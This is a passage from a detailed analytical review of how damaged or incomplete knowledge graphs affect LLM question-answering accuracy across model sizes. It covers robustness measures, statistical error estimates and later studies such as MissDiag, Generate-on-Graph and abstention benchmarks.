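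The published scores combine both kinds of failure. If ChatGPT follows instructions more strictly than Vicuna, it may reply "None" more often as the graph gets worse and lose more points, even if it is no easier to mislead. Counting questions have a similar problem. If a question asks how many buildings Gehry designed and the program has deleted two of them from the graph, a model that correctly counts the rest gets the question wrong. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect how closely a model follows the instructions and graph it is given.

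### From "noisy graphs still help" to "larger models suffer more"

In the abstract of the first version, from February 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that models "effectively handle messy, noisy, and linearized" knowledge from knowledge graphs. The finding that larger models are more susceptible appeared in the body but not in the abstract. By January 2025, when Dai and colleagues prepared the paper for a journal, they had removed "Counter-intuitive" from the title and listed this finding among the abstract's three main results. They published the study in *Knowledge-Based Systems* later that year.

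The change was not based on new damage results, since the corruption table stayed the same. Dai and colleagues call both findings "preliminary" in the body of the final version, but not in the abstract. The two messages are compatible, because a model can lose a lot of accuracy and still do better than it would without a graph.

However, the earlier message was too strong. According to the first version, accuracy "consistently improved compared to having no information at all", even with up to 90% of the triples deleted. Its conclusion extends this claim to noisy subgraphs. At 90% damage, the claim holds in 14 of 18 comparisons with closed-book scores. All four exceptions are on QALD-7. ChatGPT scored 71.45 without a graph, 62.42 with 90% deletion and 54.30 with 90% replacement. Vicuna 13B also fell below its closed-book score with both kinds of damage, but only by two or three questions,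 which could be chance.

ChatGPT's drop under replacement is about 11 questions out of 64, which is harder to dismiss. Its score was already below its closed-book score at 80% damage of either kind. QALD-7 is the set on which ChatGPT answered most of the questions correctly without a graph, so a bad graph could turn more correct answers into wrong ones. On the two harder sets, ChatGPT answered about one question in six correctly without a graph, and even a badly damaged graph raised its score slightly. The final version no longer makes the claim about 90% damage.

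Vicuna 7B seems to gain the most from a heavily corrupted graph. On QALD-7 it scored 14.35 without triples (closed-book) and 45.02 with 90% replacement. It is hard to see how such a prompt could supply the answers to almost a third of the questions. More likely, the closed-book score was too low, especially as Vicuna 13B reached 60.82 on the same questions. Dai and colleagues mention that models sometimes did not follow the required format and produced sentences or blocks of text, which the scoring program would probably reject. If Vicuna 7B did this more often without triples, its closed-book score understates its ability to answer the questions. That would also distort any measure of robustness that uses this score as a baseline.

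### What the design can and cannot show

Vicuna 7B and 13B are the only models in the test that allow a fair comparison of sizes. ChatGPT differs from them in size, training data, training methods and instruction tuning, and any of these could explain its larger losses. Two sizes from one family are also too few to establish a trend, because the difference between them may be peculiar to that pair. A better test would compare four or five sizes within one family, and ideally do the same for several families.

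The corruption table has no error bars. Another random draw of entities would have given somewhat different scores, and repeating the draws would have shown how much they vary. This variation is less of a problem for the two large question sets, where chance effects tend to average out over 2,000 questions, than for the smaller QALD-7.

The damage test also used only linearized triples. Elsewhere in the study, Dai and colleagues found that the graph's format affects accuracy considerably, but they did not test whether it also affects how much accuracy falls when the graph is damaged. All the questions come from Wikidata, whose popular entries are likely to be in a model's training data. With a private company graph, the model would have less knowledge from training to make up for the damage.

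Finally, the three models date from 2023, when ChatGPT was among the strongest systems available. Developers have since trained models to handle long prompts and prompts that contain unreliable content, so the finding may reflect how these models were trained more than their size.

### Later work

It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the size comparison. There is no known rerun with the same questions and graph damage, or later test that confirms the claim, but a rerun could easily be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. The Vicuna half would be easy to repeat because the models' parameters are public, but OpenAI has long since replaced the models that ran ChatGPT in 2023.

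Researchers have followed up other parts of the study on a larger scale. Tian, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Exploration of Knowledge Graph Alignment with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on three datasets. They found that the format of the graph mattered most and that no single order of triples suited every model. Dai and colleagues had seen the same lack of a single best order in three models. The main findings of Tian, Xing and colleagues concern how the graph is presented and do not settle whether larger models lose more when it is damaged.

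One later result appears to contradict the size claim. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025), which is about training the programs that select triples for a prompt, concludes that more capable models are less sensitive to noise in the retrieved triples. Its main analysis used a recent language model to answer from the selected triples, and a repeat used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The paper bases its conclusion on the newer model's accuracy, which tracked the share of necessary triples in the prompt more closely.

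The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count, because it sets a more capable model against a less capable one and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size. The noise also consisted of whatever a selection program retrieved by mistake, whereas Dai and colleagues inserted false facts. And if a model's accuracy rises as the prompt includes more of the necessary triples, it should fall as the prompt includes fewer. A model that ignores irrelevant facts well could therefore still lose more accuracy than a weaker one when the graph is incomplete.

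## Measuring the damage and comparing models fairly

Dai and colleagues measured robustness by subtracting one score from another. Other measures calculated from the same scores do not all rank the three models in the same order.

### Four measures

Each of the four measures uses some of three scores. The clean score, *C*, is a model's accuracy with the undamaged subgraph, and the damaged score, *D*, is its accuracy after deletion or replacement. The closed-book score, *B*, is its accuracy with no graph. For example, ChatGPT's scores on LC-QuAD 2.0 at 90% replacement are *C* = 50.60, *D* = 17.64, and *B* = 16.42.

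| Measure | Formula | ChatGPT on LC-QuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *C* − *D* | 32.96 points |
| Relative drop | (*C* − *D*) / *C* | 65% |
| Share of benefit lost | (*C* − *D*) / (*C* − *B*) | 96% |
| Damaged score minus closed-book score | *D* − *B* | 1.22 points |

Damaging the graph lowers ChatGPT's accuracy by about 33 percentage points, a 65% drop from its accuracy with the undamaged graph. The undamaged graph had raised accuracy 34.18 points above the closed-book score, so the damage removes 96% of that gain and leaves 1.22 points.

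The first two measures ignore the closed-book score, so they can't show whether an answer came from the graph or the model could have given it without one. Suppose damaging the graph lowers two models' scores from 60% to 40%, an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 33% for each. If the first model scores 0% without a graph and the second scores 40%, the first has kept two-thirds of the graph's benefit and the second has lost all of it.

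### The published scores under each measure

Of the four measures, Dai and colleagues report only the absolute drop. The other figures below follow from their scores by simple arithmetic. They are for 90% replacement on the two large question sets.

| Questions | Model | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Share of benefit lost | Damaged minus closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | ChatGPT | 32.96 | 65% | 96% | 1.22 |
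| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 13B | 25.47 | 59% | 86% | 4.04 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 7B | 20.86 | 64% | 69% | 9.38 |
| KQAPro | ChatGPT | 34.26 | 63% | 90% | 4.00 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 13B | 17.85 | 55% | 79% | 4.61 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 7B | 17.81 | 64% | 74% | 6.27 |

The larger models have a bigger absolute drop and lose a bigger share of the benefit, although the two Vicunas' absolute drops on KQAPro are practically equal. The larger models also keep fewer points of benefit, as the last column shows.

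The pattern does not hold for the relative drop. Vicuna 13B, the middle model by size, has the smallest relative drop on both sets, while ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B are within two points of each other. At 90% deletion, the 13B model again has the smallest relative drop on both sets, at 57% against 60% to 63% for the other two.

Measuring robustness by the absolute drop in score gives weak models a large advantage. ChatGPT's drop of 34.26 points on KQAPro is larger than the clean score of either Vicuna model. On LC-QuAD 2.0, its drop of 32.96 points exceeds Vicuna 7B's clean score of 32.84. Vicuna 7B could have answered every question wrong after the damage and still counted as more robust than ChatGPT on both datasets by this measure.

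At 30% replacement, Vicuna 13B loses slightly fewer points than Vicuna 7B (4.13 against 4.74 on LC-QuAD 2.0 and 2.94 against 3.05 on KQAPro). The share of benefit lost doesn't follow model size here either. On LC-QuAD 2.0 it is 14% for the 13B model and 16% for the 7B model, and on KQAPro it is 13% for both. ChatGPT loses about a fifth of its benefit on each dataset. Replacing 30% is also severe, but it is closer to the error rates of real graphs than replacing 90%.

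### Which measure suits which decision

Someone choosing a model should first compare scores at the level of damage they expect. On LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT's lead of almost 5 points over Vicuna 13B at 30% replacement might justify a higher price, but its lead of 0.1 points at 90% would not.

The absolute drop is useful for deciding how much to spend on repairing a graph. At 30% replacement on LC-QuAD 2.0, a complete repair would give ChatGPT about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions and Vicuna 13B about 4. A large drop is therefore a reason to fix the data, but only indirect evidence about the model.

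The relative drop in accuracy is fairer for comparing models that start from different levels, because it shows what proportion of each model's original accuracy remains. It suits an operator who wants to know how much worse a service will get compared with what its users are used to. But a model can have a small relative drop because it ignores the graph and answers from parametric knowledge.

The share of benefit lost comes closest to measuring how well a model uses a damaged graph, rather than the knowledge stored in its parameters. It suits research on robustness if the closed-book score is reliable.

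Whether to put the graph in the prompt depends on the score with the damaged graph minus the closed-book score. If the result is negative, the model does better without the graph, as ChatGPT did on QALD-7. A small positive result may not justify the work of finding the triples and processing a longer prompt.

That difference is an average, and it can hide harm to individual questions. If a damaged graph corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 15, the score rises by 5 points. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer with the same model's closed-book answer to the same question. Its no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieved material is at least as good, or 85% in this example. The experiments used documents instead of triples, but the measure works for either. A question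 answered wrongly both times counts as no degradation, so, as Cao and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong would seem perfectly robust. They therefore also report a version multiplied by accuracy.

### When the closed-book score is too low

An error in the closed-book score distorts the share of benefit lost, because that score is in the denominator. If formatting errors made Vicuna 7B's closed-book scores too low, the graph's benefit looks larger than it was and the share lost looks smaller.

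A modest correction to Vicuna 7B's closed-book score would change the ranking. On KQAPro, its share of benefit lost would equal Vicuna 13B's if its true score were 5.2 instead of 3.55, and ChatGPT's if it were 7.7. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the corresponding scores are 8.7 and 11.2. Without a graph, Vicuna 13B scored 10.29 on KQAPro and 13.47 on LC-QuAD 2.0, so a true score in these ranges is quite possible for Vicuna 7B on KQAPro and conceivable on LC-QuAD 2.0.

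In one test, Dai and colleagues removed the reasoning paths and left the remaining triples in the prompt. Those triples raised Vicuna 7B's score on LC-QuAD 2.0 from 2.60 to 18.37, a gain of 15.8 points, compared with 11.1 for ChatGPT and 9.7 for Vicuna 13B. The larger gain gives some reason to suspect that the triples helped the smallest model produce answers in the right form. But the triples may also have contained some of the answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that this explains the difference.

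A high closed-book score can also make the share of benefit lost unstable, because it leaves the graph less room to help. On QALD-7, the undamaged graph raised ChatGPT's score by only 11.11 points and 90% replacement lowered it by 28.26, so the share of benefit lost was 254%. This correctly indicates that the damaged graph was worse than none, but the denominator is so small that a change of two or three questions would alter the percentage substantially.

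### How much could be chance

Another sample of questions would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the accuracy as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. The 5-point error on QALD-7 comes from this formula. For a score of 43% on 2,000 questions, it gives about 1 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it covers roughly 10 points either way on the small set and 2 points on the large ones. Some of the published scores seem to include partial credit, in which case, according to Miller, the formula tends to overstate the error.

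The size claim compares two drops, which involves four scores, each with its own error. Treating those errors as independent gives these rough estimates for 90% replacement:

| Comparison of absolute drops | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT minus Vicuna 13B | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, Vicuna 13B minus Vicuna 7B | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| KQAPro, ChatGPT minus Vicuna 13B | 16.4 | 1.9 |
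| KQAPro, Vicuna 13B minus Vicuna 7B | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| QALD-7, ChatGPT minus Vicuna 7B | 7.6 | 12 |

ChatGPT's larger drops on the two big datasets are much larger than chance would explain. The difference between the Vicunas on LC-QuAD 2.0 is probably real too, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 8 points. The QALD-7 results don't support any ranking. At 30% replacement, the Vicunas' drops differ by 0.6 and 0.1 points with standard errors of about 2, so the larger one's apparent advantage isn't evidence of a real difference.

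The other measures are no more precise. Vicuna 13B's relative drop is smaller than Vicuna 7B's by 4 percentage points on LC-QuAD 2.0 (standard error about 3) and by 10 points on KQAPro (standard error about 4). Only the KQAPro difference is clearly more than chance. The two models' shares of benefit lost on KQAPro, 79% and 74%, are too close to tell apart, even if the closed-book scores are right.

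### Setting up a fair test

Cao and colleagues came closer than Dai and colleagues to testing four or five sizes from one family. They tested three models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but these came from versions 3.1 and 3.3, so they may differ in more than size. Turning off step-by-step reasoning made the Qwen and GPT models in their test noticeably less robust, so a fair comparison should use the same reasoning setting for every size.

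Each model then answers the same questions with no graph, with the undamaged subgraph, and with several levels of damage, including mild ones. For each question, all models should receive the same damaged triples in the same order. The closed-book prompt should ask for the same form of answer as the others and encourage a best guess instead of "None". Counting refusals, badly formatted replies and wrong answers separately also helps.

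Lenient scoring reduces the penalty for poor formatting. For short factual questions, Cao and colleagues first checked whether the model's reply contained the reference answer. If it did not, three other language models judged by majority vote whether the reply meant the same thing. Pairs of judges agreed in about 92% of cases.

### Random seeds and repeated answers

A random seed determines which entities or triples a program damages, so averaging results over several seeds reduces the effect of any one selection. Averaging over repeated answers to the same prompt reduces the effect of variation in the model's output.

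The gains from repetition soon diminish. Miller calculates them for questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Damage seeds follow the same logic, though the exact fractions will differ, so four or five seeds are a sensible start, and after that adding questions is probably more useful than adding seeds.

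Repeating a test on the same questions does not show how much the result depends on those questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each model gives the same answers every time, the gap will be 2 points on every rerun. It is still weak evidence that the second model is better, since a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

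Repeats also don't count as extra questions. A test with 2,000 questions and five seeds produces 10,000 answers per condition, but the five answers to one question tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

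The simplest remedy is to average each question's scores across seeds before any other analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has the same problem with several paraphrases of one question, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

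### Comparing the drops question by question

Two models given the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting their results question by question before estimating the error. For the difference between two drops, the quantity for each question is

*d* = (*C* − *D* for the larger model) − (*C* − *D* for the smaller model),

where each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or an average over seeds. If the larger model goes from right to wrong and the smaller stays right, *d* is 1. If both go from right to wrong, *d* is 0. The average of *d* is the difference between the absolute drops, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *d* divided by √*n*.

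Suppose that, over 2,000 questions with one seed, *d* is 1 for 17% of the questions, −1 for 13% and 0 for the rest, so the larger model loses 4 points more than the smaller one. The standard error is √((0.30 − 0.04²) / 2,000), or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points. If the true difference were 2 points with a similar spread, a test would need nearly 6,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, so the averages in the corruption table are not enough.

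A bootstrap is more convenient for relative drop and share of benefit lost because they are ratios. A program draws *n* questions at random with replacement, takes all the results for each drawn question, and recalculates the difference between the models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval for the share of benefit lost is very wide, the graph's benefit is probably too small for that measure to be useful.

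Five model sizes give ten pairs to compare. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits a single statistical model to all the scores, accounting for the difficulty of each question, and corrects for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and grouped comparisons of this kind. An alternative is to estimate one trend, the change in the drop for each doubling of parameters, with an interval around it.

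None of these intervals measures how the results would change with a different set of models. Researchers can estimate that by repeating the comparison in other model families, but not by adding more questions.

If the interval for the difference between models is wide and includes zero, the test may only have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 3 points, and conclude that model size makes no practical difference only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. *A Calibrated Instrument* also fixes its limits in advance, and it compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference. The equivalent check in a damage test is to run the undamaged graph twice, with its triples in a different order each time, and confirm that the measured drop is close to zero.

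### Checking for floors and ceilings

A score near the bottom of its range has little room to fall, and one near the top may hide differences between models. Some of the questions Dai and colleagues used are true-or-false, so the bottom of the range for those is about 50%, which a model can get by guessing however damaged the graph is. Reporting results separately for each type of question would show whether guessing is raising the scores on damaged graphs. If every model scores 98% with the undamaged graph, the questions may be too easy to reveal much under mild damage.

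A useful check is to repeat the analysis on only the questions that every model answers correctly with the undamaged graph and no model answers correctly without a graph. Every model then scores 100% with the undamaged graph and 0% closed-book, so absolute drop, relative drop and share of benefit lost are equal. If the larger models still lose more, neither their higher starting scores nor a faulty closed-book baseline can explain the result.

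The questions need to be selected using separate runs from those that supply the scores, because a weak model may get a question right by luck and then miss it with the same facts, which would look like damage. The selected questions will also be easier to answer from a graph than the full set and will concern more obscure facts, especially if the largest model knows a lot. The result therefore applies to questions where the model depends on the graph. Results on the full set are more relevant to a user who asks mostly about famous people and places.

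## Missing facts: results for models of different sizes

If a prompt lacks the triple giving Frank Gehry's birthplace, a model may recall Toronto from its training, infer it from other triples (such as one giving a sibling's birthplace), or decline to answer. Otherwise, it will probably guess wrong. Larger models can usually recall more facts, so missing triples should reduce their accuracy less. But they may not be any better at inference, or any more likely to decline to answer when the fact is missing.

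### Two sizes of Qwen

In MissDiag, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, two open models from Alibaba that differ mainly in size, alongside Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model received a plain list of the triples that remained after deletion by one of the four rules. The main comparison uses a severity of 30%.

The questions come from KGQAGen-10k, a dataset that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built from Wikidata with the help of a language model and describe in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. The model expands a subgraph around a chosen entity until it contains enough material for a multi-step question. It then writes the question and picks out the smallest set of triples that supports the answer. A program checks the answer by running a formal query on Wikidata. In a manual check of 300 questions, 96% were accurate.

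Wang and colleagues score the replies by F1, which gives partial credit when a question has several correct answers. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave. (Recall in this sense has nothing to do with memory.) For one question,

F1 = 2 × correct answers given / (all answers given + all correct answers).

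If three buildings are correct and the model names only one of them, the Gehry Tower, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 2 / (1 + 3), or 0.5. The table gives averages over the questions, multiplied by 100. The last column is the clean score minus the answer-adjacent drop.

| Model | Clean score | Random drop | Source-context drop | Relation-level drop | Answer-adjacent drop | Score after answer-adjacent removal |
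|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 17.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 67.9 |

The larger Qwen model's score drops less under all four removal rules. Its clean score is also higher, so its relative drop is smaller too. For answer-adjacent removal, the relative drop is 19%, compared with 25% for the smaller model. Dai and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for the two Vicuna models.

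Wang and colleagues give no error bars. With 1,050 questions, the standard error of the difference between two drops is probably between 1 and 2 points, so the gaps of more than 4 points between the Qwens under random and answer-adjacent removal are probably real, while the gaps of less than 2 points under the other two rules could be chance. Strict answer matching doesn't explain the result, because the answer-adjacent gap between the Qwens grew from 4.3 to 5.3 points when Wang and colleagues also accepted answers with the same meaning but different wording.

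Differences between model families can be larger than this effect of size. Mistral-7B loses 8 points less than Qwen2.5-7B under answer-adjacent removal, although the two are about the same size. Qwen2.5-14B still has the highest score after the removal, so someone who chose Mistral-7B for its small drop would get more wrong answers than with Qwen2.5-14B.

The size of the drop also depends on how the model gets facts from the graph. Wang and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B in Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, two systems in which the model explores the graph step by step. When answer-adjacent facts were missing, its score dropped by about 11.5 points in these systems, compared with 21.3 points with a plain list of facts. Switching to the larger Qwen while keeping the plain list reduced the drop by less. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5 or 6 points lower in these systems than with the plain list when the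 graph was undamaged, but about 4 points higher when the facts were missing.

### Which missing facts do the most harm

Removing triples next to the answer hurt all 13 systems more than any other removal rule, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing triples around the question's entity did little harm to the four language models, and three older systems trained specifically to answer questions from graphs improved, one of them (NSM) by 24 points.

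Source-context removal leaves the answer in the prompt, where a model can pick it out without completing the chain, which makes this result less surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that the deleted triples may also have been a distraction.

The harm also depends on the question. The next table averages the four language models.

| Questions | Number | Clean score | Random drop | Answer-adjacent drop |
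|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 888 | 90.8 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Several correct answers | 163 | 54.5 | 10.4 | 30.2 |
| Small subgraph | 353 | 80.5 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Medium subgraph | 527 | 87.0 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Large subgraph | 171 | 89.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

Questions with several answers lose more than half of their clean score under answer-adjacent removal. Each answer usually needs its own triple, so these questions depend on more triples that can be removed. Large subgraphs may contain other routes to the answer, as Wang and colleagues propose. The rule that at least one triple is always deleted probably contributes too, since one triple is a larger share of a small subgraph. The averages don't show whether the larger Qwen does better on the hard cases.

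### What the missing closed-book score leaves open

The main MissDiag tables have no closed-book score, so they don't show whether Qwen2.5-14B's score drops less when facts are missing because it learned more of the answers in training or because it makes better use of the remaining triples. Only the second advantage would probably carry over to a private company graph, since few of that graph's facts would have been in the training data.

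On questions with one correct answer, the average score was still about 76 after answer-adjacent removal, which deletes the triples nearest the answer first. Either some triples naming the answer survived, or the models often recalled the answer from training. Recall is plausible because Zhang and colleagues started their questions from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which cover well-known subjects. But they also found that even GPT-4.1 scored only moderately on the dataset, so recall is unlikely to explain the whole score.

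The share of the graph's benefit that each model lost is also unknown, because it depends on the model's score without a graph. If Qwen2.5-7B scored 20 without a graph, it would have lost 33% of the benefit under answer-adjacent removal. The 14B model would have lost a larger share only if it scored above 38 without a graph. A gap that wide seems unlikely for a doubling in size, so the larger model probably does better on this measure too, but only testing both models without a graph could confirm it.

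### Recalling the missing fact

An older paper, *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024), does include test scores without a graph. It proposed a system that searches the graph and, when a triple is missing, prompts the language model to supply it from parametric knowledge. For example, when Cupertino's time zone is missing, the model generates Pacific Standard Time and then checks its own answer.

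Xu and colleagues used samples of 1,000 questions from WebQSP and from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a harder set derived from it. They randomly deleted triples on the reasoning path, along with any other relation between the same two entities. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the system's top answer was correct. The last two columns are calculated from the other scores.

| Questions | Model | Complete graph | 40% of path triples deleted | No graph | Absolute drop | Share of benefit lost |
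|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 11.4 | 67% |
| CWQ | GPT-4 | 75.2 | 60.4 | 55.6 | 14.8 | 76% |
| CWQ | Qwen-1.5-72B | 63.3 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 14.1 | 87% |
| CWQ | Llama-3-70B | 59.6 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 5.0 | 89% |
| WebQSP | GPT-3.5 | 78.7 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 12.1 | 75% |
| WebQSP | GPT-4 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 47% |
| WebQSP | Qwen-1.5-72B | 77.9 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 7.7 | 60% |
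| WebQSP | Llama-3-70B | 77.4 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 3.0 | 45% |

GPT-4 loses more than GPT-3.5 on CWQ and much less on WebQSP, by either measure. The CWQ difference could be chance, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran Think-on-Graph with these two models. GPT-4 is the more capable model, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, so we can learn little about the effect of parameter count by comparing them.

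Qwen-1.5-72B and Llama-3-70B are almost the same size, but missing facts lowered Qwen's score on CWQ by 14.1 points and Llama's by 5.0. Llama's drop was smaller because it could already answer more questions without a graph and gained only 5.6 points from the complete one. Missing facts still removed nearly all of that gain.

A system may not use the relevant facts its model already knows. With 80% of the path triples deleted, every graph-based system that Xu and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5 scored below the same model with an ordinary prompt and no graph. Generate-on-Graph scored 34.4 on CWQ and 56.5 on WebQSP, against 37.6 and 63.3 for the ordinary prompt. In one analysis, about 70% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came directly from paths in the graph, and less than 10% combined the graph with the model's own knowledge.

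The answer keys are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of the WebQSP examples and 49% of the CWQ examples correct. Some answers are out of date. For a WebQSP question about the current president of Peru, the key lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A model can be marked correct for copying his name from an old graph, then marked wrong for recalling a later president when the triple is removed. Zhang and colleagues also checked small samples from LC-QuAD and KQAPro and judged 38% and 67% correct, so the scores of Dai and colleagues need similar caution.

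Random deletion also imitates real gaps imperfectly. In *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a successor test from real updates to knowledge, so the missing facts are ones the graph had not yet recorded. Recent facts may also be missing from a model's training data, which would reduce a larger model's advantage.

### Inferring the missing fact

Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent systems from answering from memory by replacing names with random numbers, and they deleted only triples that the rest of the graph supports. They then measured how often a system still gave the answer whose triple they had deleted, because many questions have several correct answers and an ordinary score can give credit for one of the others.

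Their results for Generate-on-Graph show that an ordinary score can miss a large drop in performance. On the graph of family relationships, the system gave at least one correct answer to 60% of the questions with the complete graph and 58% with the incomplete one. But the share of questions for which it gave the deleted answer fell from about 58% to 16%. On a graph drawn from Freebase, that share fell from 26% to 5%. Because numbers replaced the names, the system had no useful knowledge to recall, and it seldom inferred the answer from the other triples.

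Six other systems showed the same pattern on all three graphs. In about 70% of the failures, the system had not found the triples that support the answer, and in the other 30% it had them and still answered wrongly. In one such case, the system was asked who Ian Holm's spouse was and retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton. It answered "Marriage", probably because it had also retrieved triples about types of union.

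When Zhou and colleagues supplied all the necessary triples and the rule for combining them, GPT-3.5-turbo found the deleted answer in 84% to 88% of cases, depending on the graph, and GPT-4o in 90% to 94%. The more capable model did better, but the gap is modest. The two models come from different generations and their sizes are unpublished, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

Training may matter more than size here. Reasoning on Graphs, which uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, lost 6.6 points by a lenient score when the graph became incomplete. Plan-on-Graph lost 12.3 points using GPT-3.5-turbo, which is presumably larger. Only Reasoning on Graphs had trained on questions from the same dataset. *GR-Agent*, a follow-up, concentrates on the search instead, giving the model tools for exploring the graph and a memory for possible evidence. It performs about as well as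 the trained systems.

Restoring the ordinary names raised the scores of all the systems Zhou and colleagues compared, whereas Freebase's official codes helped no more than random numbers. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memory, which is probably right, but names also help in other ways. From the names alone, a model can identify Toronto as a city and rule out "office building" as a birthplace, even if it has learned nothing about Gehry. The gain from names is therefore an upper limit on the gain from recalling the missing fact.

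### Declining to answer

If a model can neither recall nor infer the birthplace, the best reply is that the facts provided are not enough. F1 gives this reply no credit, so in MissDiag a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that invents a city. A test that counts refusals and invented answers separately can show whether larger models are safer when facts are missing.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with retrieved text instead of triples. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. Human annotators judged the context insufficient for 52 of 115 difficult questions. The table shows how many of those 52 each model answered correctly, declined to answer or got wrong, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

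| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |

Gemini Flash is the lighter version of Gemini Pro, though Google hasn't published the size of either. Pro gave 21 wrong answers to Flash's 10, but only one more correct answer. The difference in wrong answers is probably more than chance, but it comes from 52 questions and a single pair of models. Gemma, a fairly small model, was wrong more often than GPT-4o, and on larger question sets it generally gave the most wrong answers. The results therefore don't support a simple rule that larger models give more wrong answers.

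Adding text to the prompt can make a model less likely to decline to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text and 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that change is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues found that when the text did not contain the answer, models answered wrongly more often than they declined. An incomplete graph could have the same effect if a few relevant triples make the model more confident than it should be.

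Broader tests also give little reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, and found scaling "of little use". Additional training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A careful instruction in the prompt helped but did not eliminate the problem.

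Size may do more to prevent needless refusals. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer although the prompt contained enough information. Qwen3-235B did so in 12% of cases, and smaller open models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to do so more often. These models come from different families, so something other than size could explain the difference. A small model may also refuse often because it fails to find the answer in the prompt.

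A fair test of abstention needs an answerable and an unanswerable version of each question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) creates such pairs for language puzzles by deleting a single example from a solvable puzzle to make it unsolvable. A graph test could ask where Gehry was born, with and without his birthplace triple in the prompt. To keep the model from answering from memory, the test would replace names with numbers or use facts too obscure to recall. The model should answer when the triple is present and decline when it is missing. Running such pairs on several sizes of one model family would show whether larger models are better at telling the two apart.

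## False facts: when the graph contradicts what the model knows

Suppose a triple in the prompt gives Los Angeles as Frank Gehry's birthplace, but the model learned in training that he was born in Toronto. The model can follow the triple and answer "Los Angeles", rely on its training and answer "Toronto", or give another wrong answer, such as "Chicago". If it never learned where Gehry was born, it has no correct answer to recall and will probably follow the triple.

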